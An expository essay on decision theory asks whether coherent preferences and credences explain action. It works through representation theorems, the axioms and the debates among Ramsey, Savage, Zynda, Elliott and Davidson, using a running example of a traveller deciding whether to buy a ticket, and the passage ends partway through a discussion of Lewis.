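# Coherent preferences and beliefs as an explanation of rational action, and whether real agents have them

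## What decision theory says a coherent agent is

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how agents with goals choose when they are unsure what their actions will bring about. It began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat corresponded about how to divide the stakes of a gambling game that breaks off early. Pascal proposed giving each player the average sum he could expect to win. Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea from there to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 averaged the satisfaction that money brings instead of the money itself, and then to the axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The modern theory holds that a rational agent has consistent preferences and beliefs, and that such an agent acts as if it were maximising an average called its expected utility.

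Economists use decision theory to model buyers and insurers, philosophers use it to say what practical rationality is, and some theorists of artificial intelligence use it to work out how capable machines would behave. Many of them also hold the stronger view that an agent's actions fit together because its preferences and beliefs are consistent. On this view, consistency explains why someone who books a journey in March is packing for it in May. This is a claim about what agents are actually like, so it could be false even if the theory gave perfect advice.

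### The terms and the formula

A preference is a ranking of one prospect above another. A prospect may be a single outcome, such as a week at the sea, or a gamble over several outcomes. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether the ranking is a mental state or only a pattern in the agent's choices. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for what the agent is certain is false to 1 for what it is certain is true. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome.

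The statistician Leonard Savage, whose book of 1954 extended the theory from lotteries with known odds to ordinary uncertainty, sorted every decision into acts, states and outcomes. States are the ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and an act yields one outcome in each state. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in the states:

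EU(A) = P(S₁) · u(O₁) + P(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + P(Sₙ) · u(Oₙ)

Here P(S₁) is the agent's credence in the first state, and u(O₁) is the utility of what A leads to in that state.

Suppose a traveller, Mira, is deciding whether to buy a non-refundable ticket for a trip that a strike might cancel. Her utilities are 1 for the trip, 0.6 for staying at home with the money and 0 for staying at home without it. Her credence in a strike is 0.2.

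| | No strike (0.8) | Strike (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | trip: 1 | home without the money: 0 | 0.8 |
| Do not buy | home with the money: 0.6 | home with the money: 0.6 | 0.6 |

Buying has the higher sum, so Mira buys. She would have bought as long as her credence in a strike was below 0.4, the point at which the two sums are equal.

Few people could find a number like Mira's 0.6 by introspection. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, supplied a method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with holiday destinations. The best outcome is set at 1 and the worst at 0. The agent then chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery over the other two, and the odds are adjusted until the agent is indifferent. Mira is indifferent when the lottery gives her a 0.6 chance of the trip and a 0.4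 chance of sitting at home without the money, so the money's utility is 0.6. Her utilities therefore represent only how she compares the outcomes, and the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. Multiplying all three numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives 5 for the trip, 3.4 for the money and 1 for going without both. Buying still beats not buying, now by 4.2 to 3.4, and no choice changes. For the same reason, comparing Mira's 0.6 with another person's 0.6 can't show which of them values the money more.

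A week later the union calls a ballot. Mira's old credence in a ballot was 0.8 given a strike and 0.2 given no strike. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence, makes her new credence in a strike equal to her old credence in a strike given a ballot. Her old credence in both a strike and a ballot was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and her old credence in a ballot was 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so her new credence in a strike is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

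The money is now gone, and Mira cannot travel unless she prepares. If we ignore the trouble of packing, preparing is worth 0.5 and not preparing is worth 0, so she packs. When a friend with the same utilities and the same credence asks whether to book, Mira says no, because for a new buyer the ticket is worth 0.5 and the money 0.6. She would also accept a refund if the carrier offered one. One set of utilities and one set of credences, revised once, explain all of these choices and the original purchase, though the combination may look odd.

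### The four axioms

An agent is coherent when its credences obey the rules of probability (Mira's credences in a strike and in no strike sum to 1) and its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms constrain preferences over lotteries.

1. Completeness: for any prospects A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. Mira can rank the trip against the money.
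2. Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A. Mira ranks the trip above the money and the money above going without both, so she ranks the trip above going without both.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. For Mira, a 0.6 chance of the trip matches the money.
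4. Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes a lottery that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C, at least as much as one that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C. Mira would rather toss a coin for the trip or nothing than toss it for the money or nothing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, its preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. Philosophers call such a result a representation theorem. The axioms don't limit what an agent may want, so Mira could be just as coherent if she dreaded travel and loved strikes.

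All four axioms can be disputed. Completeness is trivial if a preference is just what an agent would choose, since an agent given two options must end up with one of them. It is much less obvious if a preference is a judgement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the options are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is hard to see why everyone must have a view about which is better. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without violating the other axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences worse off by its own standards. Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Even people who think they would refuse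 every such gamble will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under both options, and many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The change affected both options equally, so switching violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums fits both choices. Yet plenty of people see nothing irrational in switching.

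### From coherence to an explanation of action

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". On this view, Mira's credences and utilities are a tidier version of the ordinary explanation of her purchase, that she wanted to go and thought a strike unlikely. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the ambition as giving both the reasons for a choice and its causes, though she doubts that the theory can do this directly.

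1. The agent has coherent preferences, credences and utilities.
2. These attitudes rank the acts open to the agent.
3. The ranking produces the act.
4. The same attitudes, updated on evidence, operate at each choice, so that acts on different days fit together.

Step 2 works only if the agent has a ranking that covers whatever acts become available. The agent's attitude structure (the whole set of its preferences, credences and utilities, with the relations among them) must therefore be rich, meaning that it covers every prospect the theory ranks, including those the agent has never considered. For their theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent who ranks two lotteries also ranks every lottery that has those two as prizes. Savage assumes preferences over every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. Mira's problem has two states and three outcomes, so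 it contains nine such acts, including some that yield the trip when a strike has cancelled it. With ten states and ten outcomes, there would be ten billion acts.

Realistic states and outcomes are also far more detailed than Mira's. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, begins with a four-cell table for deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, then concedes that it is hopelessly underspecified because it leaves out, among much else, how much money she would have. Savage called a problem that specifies everything relevant a "grand world" problem. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that a lottery prize could be a donkey wearing a blue hat, so an agent equipped for every possible decision needs an attitude to that as well. Kim concludes that no human being is so equipped, because a complete description of a state of the world is too complex for anyone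 to grasp. A similar worry applies to machines. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats the theorems that derive utility maximisation from axioms as one answer to why agents should behave like utility maximisers, but counts it a serious drawback that the picture assumes unlimited computing power.

Explaining what Mira has done so far takes only three utilities and a credence in one event, and the donkey plays no part. But the explanation was supposed to extend to whatever she does next. And if utilities are just a way of describing preferences, even her 0.6 depends on a comparison with a lottery that nobody has offered her. A realist about attitudes, who holds that credences and utilities are states inside the agent, can resist the point about the 0.6 but not the point about her future actions.

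Step 4 requires the attitudes to be integrated, meaning that the same credences and utilities govern all of the agent's choices. Kim separates the judgements that an agent uses in a particular decision from the background attitudes that stay fairly stable between decisions. Decision theorists typically assume that the judgements express the background attitudes, but this assumption may be false. Kim imagines Steve, who prefers seafood to steak when he plans a holiday but not when he chooses lunch. Each set of preferences could satisfy all four axioms on its own, but we could not predict his lunch from his holiday plans. Mira would be in the same position if the money were worth 0.6 to her when she advised her friend and 0.3 when the refund offer came. She would tell her friend to keep the money and then decline her own refund, and no single value for the money yields both preferences.

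The verb in step 3 requires attitudes that cause behaviour, so that a change in the attitude changes the behaviour accordingly. If the money had been worth 0.9 to Mira, she should not have bought the ticket. But many economists do not use "utility" to mean anything that could produce a choice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes an operational interpretation on which utility simply measures preference and choice reveals preference, with no gap between what an agent chooses and what it prefers. If there is no gap, the ranking is just the pattern of choices under another description, so it cannot produce those choices as step 3 requires.

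Philosophers mostly prefer the psychological reading. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that it is better for describing behaviour, but that the normative theory also needs the behavioural reading. Thoma sides with the economists in favouring the behavioural reading. Common-sense explanations cite coarse desires, such as the desire for coffee, whereas the preferences in the theory concern very specific outcomes, such as coffee in the morning, on a day without hurry, with enough left for a flatmate. She finds it implausible that people have such specific mental states behind every sensible choice. Some choices come from habit and some from long deliberation, and the behavioural reading fits them all as long as they are consistent. It is this general because it leaves out what causes the choices, but step 3 is a claim about those causes.

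An agent's attitudes can have some of these properties without being rich, integrated and causally effective all at once. Someone who has a complete and stable ranking but acts from habit has rich and integrated attitudes that are not causally effective. Steve's attitudes may be causally effective at each meal without being integrated.

### Advice, interpretation and description

Buchak distinguishes three uses of decision theory. In the normative use, the theory sets a standard for what an agent ought to do. Given what Mira wants and believes, she ought to buy, and she can meet this standard without doing any arithmetic. Thoma adds in her survey of the theory that a good standard could be a bad method for making decisions, if people who attempt the calculation do worse than people who follow simple rules.

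In the interpretive use, an observer assumes that the agent is more or less rational and works backwards to the agent's attitudes. Suppose an observer knows Mira's credences, sees her buy when the chance of a strike is 0.2, and hears her say that she would not buy at 0.5. The money must then be worth between 0.5 and 0.8 to her, on a scale where having neither the money nor the trip is 0 and having the trip is 1. Ramsey measured degrees of belief by inferences of this sort, and Lewis, following Donald Davidson, made them part of a theory of how people understand one another.

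It is mainly psychologists and economists who use decision theory descriptively, to model what people actually choose. When people depart from expected utility in regular ways, these researchers change the model. For instance, prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, includes a phase in which the decision-maker simplifies the options before weighing them.

The claim that coherence explains action belongs to the interpretive and descriptive uses of decision theory. Even a good argument that rational agents ought to obey the axioms doesn't show that any agent does. Buchak assigns explanation by beliefs and desires to the interpretive use and prediction to the descriptive, though she admits this division is too coarse. She does not think interpretation requires perfect obedience to the axioms. Someone who usually gets up at seven to run but occasionally oversleeps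 still prefers to exercise in the morning. The interpreter finds the coherent set of preferences closest to the agent's actual ones and infers the agent's beliefs and desires from it. This is a sensible way to treat lapses, but it requires a coherent set close to the actual preferences. Buchak accepts that an agent without one counts as unintelligible, and that the interpretive project would be undermined if descriptive research showed that people's beliefs and desires shift with the way a choice is presented.

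## Deriving beliefs and utilities from consistent preferences

An interpreter who infers an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices needs some reason to think that the choices determine them. Representation theorems are the usual reason. They derive numerical utilities, and in some cases credences too, from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Their proofs also give procedures for finding those numbers. Applying these procedures to Mira shows what each axiom is for and how many preferences she would need.

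### Utilities from lotteries

Mira's utility is 1 for the trip and 0 for getting neither the trip nor the money. Her utility of 0.6 for the money means that she is indifferent between having the money for certain and von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery, which gives her a 0.6 chance of the trip and otherwise nothing.

Continuity guarantees that such a point exists. Without it, Mira could prefer the money to any lottery with even the slightest risk of leaving her with nothing. She would then turn down even a 0.999 chance of the trip, and any utility below 1 would be too low for the money. A utility of 1 would be too high, because it would make the money as good as the trip, and she prefers the trip.

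Independence ensures that there is only one such point. We can represent the lotteries with a 0.6 and a 0.7 chance of the trip as two sets of a hundred tickets. Tickets 1 to 60 win the trip in both sets and tickets 71 to 100 win nothing in both, so the sets differ only on tickets 61 to 70, which win the trip only in the second set. Mira prefers the trip to nothing, so by independence she prefers the second set. (The proof needs a version of independence that preserves strict preference as well as "at least as much".) She therefore always prefers a higher chance of the trip, so she can't be indifferent at both 0.6 and 0.7.

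The same axiom carries the 0.6 over to gambles that nobody has offered her. Take a raffle with an even chance of the trip or the money. Mira finds the money exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the trip, so she should be indifferent if the organiser replaces the money with that lottery. The raffle now gives her the trip with an overall chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which makes its utility 0.8. In general, a coherent agent finds a lottery over outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, with chances p₁ to pₙ, exactly as good as a single chance of the best outcome, and the size of that chance is

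p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + … + pₙ · u(Oₙ)

This is the lottery's expected utility. Since a bigger chance of the best outcome is always better, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The argument assumes that the agent cares only about the overall odds, so it doesn't apply to someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw. When it does apply, the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

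### Credences from bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known chances, but the chance of a strike isn't given. An observer who sees Mira buy a ticket can't tell whether she thinks a strike is unlikely or just doesn't care much about the money. Ramsey had already found a way to separate the two in his 1926 essay. He looked at how far a person would act on a belief, and didn't rely on introspection because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with no feeling at all. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs the many steps his essay leaves out.

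The method starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars. Suppose Mira is indifferent between "the trip if there is a storm, nothing if there isn't" and "nothing if there is a storm, the trip if there isn't". If her credence in a storm is c, the bets are worth c and 1 − c, which are equal only if c is one half.

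The observer can use this proposition to place Mira's utilities on a scale. He finds that she values a day at the coast exactly as much as the bet on the storm. The bet is worth halfway between 0 and 1, so the day at the coast is worth 0.5. She values a weekend in the hills as much as a storm bet between the trip and the day at the coast, so the weekend is worth 0.75. Mira ranks the money between the day and the weekend. Halving that interval three times places the money between 0.59375 and 0.625, and the observer can keep halving to narrow the range as far as he likes.

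Credences in everything else then follow from bets. Let Z be an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as a bet that yields X if P is true and Y if it is false. Then

credence in P = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y))

Mira's ticket is a bet of this kind, since it gives her the trip if there is no strike and nothing if there is one. If she finds it exactly as good as some outcome worth 0.8, her credence in no strike is 0.8. Ramsey had to assume that the choice of prizes doesn't affect this credence. If the prize were the money, worth 0.6, instead of the trip, the matching outcome should be worth 0.48, which again gives a credence of 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8.

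Bradley stresses that Ramsey presupposed expected utility theory throughout. The storm bet reveals a credence of one half only if Mira already values bets by averaging their prizes. Bradley thinks this weakens Ramsey's case that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities, but that the method still works as a measurement, since every measurement relies on some theory of the thing measured. The assumption matters a great deal, though, for the claim that coherence explains action. The method measures the strength of Mira's attitudes by assuming that they produce her preferences in the way the theory describes, so it can't also be evidence that they do.

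Ramsey's method also needs infinitely many outcomes, because one of his axioms requires an outcome midway in value between any two. There has to be one between the day at the coast and the weekend in the hills, another between that and the weekend, and so on. To prove that the credences are probabilities, Ramsey also assumed that for any proposition and any level of value, there is a world of that value in which the proposition is true. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and instead assumes that, for any two possibilities, some further circumstance could make the first exactly as good as the second. For example, some addition to a strike would have to make it exactly as good, for Mira, as a week at the sea.

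The neutral proposition is also a problem, because no proposition is neutral towards every prospect. Whether there is a storm on Mars, for example, affects the value of "the trip if there is a storm". Bradley weakens the definition of neutrality to avoid this, and Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions.

### Savage's theorem and the price of uniqueness

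In 1954, Savage began with comparisons between bets, which required neither printed chances nor a special proposition. If Mira would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she thinks the first event more likely. A coin that she regards as fair can turn such comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If she would rather bet on a strike than on 204 of those sequences, but would rather bet on 205 of them than on a strike, her credence in a strike is between 0.1992 and 0.2002. More tosses narrow this range. Once the observer has her credences, he can build lotteries out of ordinary events and find her utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

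Some of Savage's axioms are plausible requirements of rationality. An agent's preferences should form a consistent ranking. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should depend only on their outcomes in the other states. This is Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. Replacing an outcome with a better one should not make an act worse.

His other assumptions are structural. They ensure there are enough preferences for the construction to work, and violating them does not seem irrational. The agent must prefer some outcome to another. It must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Its comparisons of likelihood must be fine enough that any event can be divided into smaller ones without end, which requires uncountably many states. Mathematicians have since proved versions of his result with finitely many states, but these need richness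 elsewhere, such as a continuous range of outcomes.

Savage can't leave out the impossible acts, because he ranks outcomes by ranking acts that yield the same outcome in every state, such as one that gives Mira a trip whether or not there is a strike. No carrier could sell her a ticket that guarantees this, so she can't reveal a preference for it by buying it. A theory on which preferences are just choices therefore has to explain what it would be for her to choose it.

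Mira's case shows that these assumptions are more than a mathematical convenience, because a modest number of preferences would not be enough in practice to determine an agent's beliefs and utilities. The table lists her nine acts from best to worst. The third column gives their expected utilities with her actual attitudes, and the fourth gives them for someone who thinks a strike half as likely but cares more about the money.

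| If there is no strike | If there is a strike | Strike 0.2, money 0.6 | Strike 0.1, money 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trip | trip | 1 | 1 |
| trip | money | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| trip | nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| money | trip | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| money | money | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| money | nothing | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| nothing | trip | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| nothing | money | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The acts are in the same order in both columns. An observer who knew Mira's preference between every pair of acts, including the impossible ones, could not tell which attitudes were hers. The ranking fits any credence between 0 and one third that there will be a strike, as long as the money has a suitable value.

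More bets would help. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a strike would rather stake the trip on a strike than on three heads in a row, which has a chance of 0.125, and someone with a credence of 0.1 would do the opposite. But adding three coin tosses turns two states into sixteen, which with three outcomes gives more than 43 million acts. The demand for richness arises because a sparse set of preferences, even if coherent, fits many different sets of attitudes, and only a very large set narrows them down to one. Jeffrey's more lenient requirement, that the agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without breaking the other axioms, doesn't solve this problem, because Mira could fill her gaps in ways that imply different credences.

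Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, reports that the extra assumptions the theorems need to show that a representation is unique, rather than just that one exists, are widely regarded as their least plausible. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who found "mostly smoke and mirrors" in how the theorems obtain unique representations. An explanation of Mira's purchase that relies on her credence being exactly 0.2 therefore needs either a vast number of preferences or evidence other than her preferences.

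### From "can be described as" to "has"

If Mira does have the vast stock of preferences, and all of them obey the axioms, then she can be described as maximising expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that anything follows about her state of mind. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

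They also imagine Sherlock Holmes as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now believes that one course of action will endanger Irene Adler, and he greatly values endangering her, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, Savage's construction yields the credences and utilities he had before the blow. His actual attitudes have no causal effect, at least on this choice, and he no longer has the ones that the construction yields.

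A critic may reply that such a man is impossible, because beliefs and desires are by their nature connected to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this connection is a further assumption, which may be true but which no representation theorem proves.

Other difficulties arise even if we grant that some beliefs and desires do produce the preferences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences which fit probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, provided that the agent combines them with utilities in a different way. In his example the new degree of belief in a proposition E is

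b(E) = 9 · p(E) + 1

where p(E) is the ordinary credence. The scale now runs from 1 to 10. Mira's belief that there will be no strike has strength 8.2 and her belief that there will be one has strength 2.8. These sum to 11, although certainty is only 10. To value an act, she multiplies each outcome's utility by the strength of her belief in the corresponding state, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

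V(A) = [b(S₁) · u(O₁) − u(O₁)] + … + [b(Sₙ) · u(Oₙ) − u(Oₙ)]

Buying the ticket comes to (8.2 − 1) + 0 = 7.2. Not buying comes to (4.92 − 0.6) + (1.68 − 0.6) = 5.4. Both are nine times the old figures, and the same holds for every act, so no preference changes. Zynda concludes that the theorems support the view that rational people have probabilistic beliefs only if we deny that degrees of belief are real, hold that only comparisons such as "more likely than" are real, or have some further reason, such as simplicity, to pick the probabilistic description as the true one.

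Meacham and Weisberg argue that comparisons alone don't capture people's beliefs, because people can think one thing much more likely than another, and the size of the difference affects what they do. For example, nobody needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a former president being an alien, but deciding which of two former politicians is more likely to be an alien takes a little longer.

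### Which rival descriptions are really different

In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott answers Zynda differently. The numbers 8.2 and 0.8 may be two ways of writing the same belief, as 2 kilograms and 2,000 grams are two ways of writing the same mass. Zynda's new scale changes more than the unit, because beliefs on it no longer add up in the usual way. But Elliott points out that lengths could also have such a scale. We could number rods so that the number for two rods laid end to end was the product of their separate numbers instead of the sum. Physicists would have to rewrite Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, but springs would behave as before.

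Zynda rewrites the formula along with the scale, so Elliott proposes a test for when two theories describe the same psychology. One fixed translation must convert the credences and another the utilities, each applied to one number at a time, and the translated attitudes must always yield the same preferences as the originals. By this test, Zynda's alternative describes the same psychology as the ordinary theory, because subtracting 1 from each of its credences and dividing the result by 9 recovers the ordinary credence, and the utilities stay the same.

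Other alternatives fail the test. Some theories add a risk function, which adjusts the agent's credences before they weight the outcomes. Suppose Mira's credence that there will be no strike is 0.64 and her risk function takes the square root. The weight on the trip is again 0.8, and she buys as before. But this Mira is less confident that the trains will run and more willing to take a chance, and Elliott counts her as psychologically different from the original.

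The most troubling alternative lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. Suppose Mira's credence in a strike is 0.5, but she cares four times as much about everything if there is no strike. The trip is then worth 1.6 to her, and the money is worth 0.96 if there is no strike and 0.24 if there is one. Buying comes to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, and not buying comes to 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.6. These match the original figures, and the same holds for every act over the two states. By Elliott's test, this alternative really does differ from the original, because no single translation can turn the money's old value of 0.6 into both 0.96 and 0.24.

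Savage's uniqueness result does not rule this Mira out. It shows that only one set of probabilities fits the preferences if each outcome has the same value in every state, which is an assumption about the agent's mind. Adding more acts over the same states and outcomes would not help, since the two descriptions agree on all of them. Elliott's test is a good reply to the worry that Zynda's formula makes credences unreal. But it also makes clear that a Mira with a credence of 0.2 differs from a Mira with a credence of 0.5, and we can't tell from her preferences which she is, though we might from her surprise when the union announces a strike.

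### People who break the axioms, and a monk who wants nothing

So far Mira's preferences have met all the theorems' conditions. The theorems guarantee credences and utilities only when preferences meet those conditions, so they provide none for someone who switches in Allais's choices. Meacham and Weisberg regard this as a serious defect in any attempt to use the theorems to say what beliefs and desires are, and they consider several repairs.

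One response is that people come close enough to satisfying the axioms, and Buchak's interpreter also works on this basis. Meacham and Weisberg object that other theories, including later versions of prospect theory, approximate people's choices better at the same level of abstraction. Expected utility theory does capture some rough truths, such as that people tend to stake more on what they believe more strongly, but these were already common knowledge.

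Another repair is to say what attitudes people would have if they obeyed the axioms. But there is no evidence about such people, and they might obey the axioms for some other reason, for instance with beliefs that have no numerical strengths. A defender of the theorems could also define credences and utilities as whatever numbers the theorem supplies. On that definition, most people have neither, and the advice to maximise expected utility is empty, because anyone who has credences already follows it.

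In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek challenged the link between belief and preference. They imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but who is indifferent among all things, so he has beliefs but no preferences. Since all outcomes are equally good to him, all bets are too, whatever he believes, and Ramsey's formula for his credence becomes 0 divided by 0.

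Elliott argues, in his paper on the monk, that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be so indifferent. Perhaps no one could, since even a monk would presumably rather avoid pain. But ordinary agents with plenty of preferences can raise the same problem whenever two sets of beliefs fit all the preferences they have, as with Mira's nine acts. Elliott accepts that an agent's actual preferences don't always determine its beliefs.

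Elliott denies that this refutes the tradition of Ramsey and Savage. Ramsey took a belief to be a cause of preferences, separate from them, and wanted to know what gives it a particular strength. Both he and Savage allowed that people who break the axioms have degrees of belief. Their theorems cover only agents whose preferences determine their credences, and the monk isn't one of them. Elliott thinks the relation between beliefs and preferences is still the best account of why beliefs have measurable strengths. An agent with a credence of two thirds in a proposition, for example, values a bet on it two thirds of the way from the worse prize to the better one. Most alternatives to expected utility theory keep some version of this relation with adjustments, so he expects it to hold up even where the theory fails to describe people. This defence is sensible, but it explains only what the numbers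 would measure in an agent whose beliefs and desires produce its preferences in roughly this way, which is less than the theorems' admirers often claim.

Elliott himself is sceptical of using the theorems to discover an agent's attitudes from its choices. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021), he argues that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined for an interpreter who starts from physical facts alone. He thinks the theorems seem to show otherwise because of how they represent choices. An observer who describes Mira's purchase as "the trip if there is no strike, nothing if there is" has already assumed that she knows what a ticket does. If she believed that strikers always let holidaymakers through, she could buy the same ticket from the same clerk, and it would be a different act in Savage's sense. Interpretivists, who hold that to have attitudes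 is to be best interpreted as having them, can also appeal to other considerations, such as which beliefs Mira's evidence supports.

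## What kind of explanation coherence gives

Suppose Mira really does have a credence of 0.2 in a strike and a utility of 0.6 for the money, and someone says that she bought the ticket because of them. Philosophers and economists read that "because" in different ways. On a causal reading, the credence and utility are inner states that led her to buy. Interpretivists hold that without a good deal of coherence she would have no beliefs or desires at all. Many economists think the explanation only places the purchase in a pattern of choices. The philosopher David Velleman thinks coherence lets Mira make sense of her own conduct. Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, has argued for a view on which her coherence explains nothing, because it is a side effect of responding correctly to reasons.

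Two imaginary machines help separate these readings. Both advise travellers who share Mira's tastes. A traveller chooses one of two questions, whether to buy a ticket or whether to swap one for a refund, and enters the chance of a strike as a whole percentage from 0 to 100. The calculator stores Mira's three utilities, works out the expected utility of each option and prints the better one, so it recommends the ticket whenever the chance of a strike is below 40 per cent. The look-up machine stores no utilities. It has a table of 202 answers, one for each combination of question and percentage, and prints the matching one. The two machines always give the same answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a vastly larger look-up machine, with a stored reply for every stage of any conversation up to a fixed length. He used it to argue that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced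 as well as on the behaviour itself.

### Attitudes as inner causes

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson asked what separates a reason someone has from the reason for which she acts. Mira wants to go on the trip, but she may also want to help the clerk, who she knows would earn a commission on her ticket. Buying the ticket would make sense given either desire, so something else must determine which one was her reason. Davidson answered that her reason is the desire and matching belief that caused her to buy it.

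Carl Hempel had come to a similar view from the philosophy of science in "Rational Action" (1961). He rejected the idea that a historian explains an action by showing that it was the appropriate thing to do. Showing that it was sensible for Mira to buy doesn't explain why she bought, he argued, because people often fail to do the sensible thing. He therefore added two premises: that Mira was a rational agent at the time, and that any rational agent in her situation would buy. He treated rationality as a broad disposition that a person can have or lack, much as a piece of iron can be magnetic or not.

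On this account, Mira's particular attitudes explain why she bought the ticket. If Hempel is right, her general disposition to act on them is also part of the explanation. The account would be wrong about Mira if she would have bought the ticket whatever her credence and utilities had been, so it requires her attitudes to be causally effective. Explaining a single purchase requires very little richness in her attitudes, and they need to be integrated only when they also have to explain the packing and the advice to her friend.

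A belief and a desire can cause an act without being the agent's reasons for it, as Davidson himself showed in 1973. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the man's fall, but he didn't drop the man for that reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an act to be the agent's reasons for it. Decision theory suggests part of an answer, which is that they must cause it through a ranking of the available acts, and the climber's hands slipped before he had ranked any.

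Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, rejects Davidson's argument as unsound. He finds no objective grounds for thinking that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner causes. He thinks recent psychology experiments fit better with Gilbert Ryle's proposal that people treat beliefs as patterns of living that give behaviour a context. On that proposal, saying that Mira thought a strike unlikely places her purchase alongside other things she does, such as telling her mother which train she will be on. If Curry is right about what people mean, Mira's brain could still contain states that work as credences and utilities are supposed to, but defenders of the causal account could no longer appeal to common sense. They would have to rely on evidence about how choices come about.

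The causal account separates the two machines. If an engineer changes the calculator's 0.6 to 0.9, it stops recommending the ticket once the chance of a strike reaches 10 per cent, and 60 of its 202 answers change together. The look-up machine has no such number, so the engineer would have to rewrite 60 rows to get the same result, and could easily miss one. That the machine assigned the money a value of only 0.6 therefore explains why the calculator recommended a ticket, but not why the look-up machine did. If the engineer originally filled the table by copying the calculator's answers, the 0.6 did help to cause the answers in the table, but only once, before any traveller asked, and changing it now would not affect them.

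### Coherence as a condition for having attitudes

Davidson came to think that Hempel's premise about rationality added nothing. In "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), he argued that nobody could have beliefs and desires without being largely consistent, so rationality is not a further trait that only some people with beliefs and desires have. He had earlier compared this with measuring length. We can assign lengths to rods only because "longer than" is transitive. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third and the third longer than the first, we would suspect our measurements before we suspected the rods. Likewise, if Mira seemed to prefer the trip to the money, the money to nothing and nothing to the trip, an interpreter should first suspect that he had misread her.

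In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis describes an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Several principles jointly constrain the answer. Under a principle of charity, the interpreter credits Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires that his life and evidence ought to have given him. Lewis's Rationalization Principle links these attitudes to what Karl does. As Buchak explains, it amounts to the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility given their own beliefs and desires, and Lewis thought it close to true by definition.

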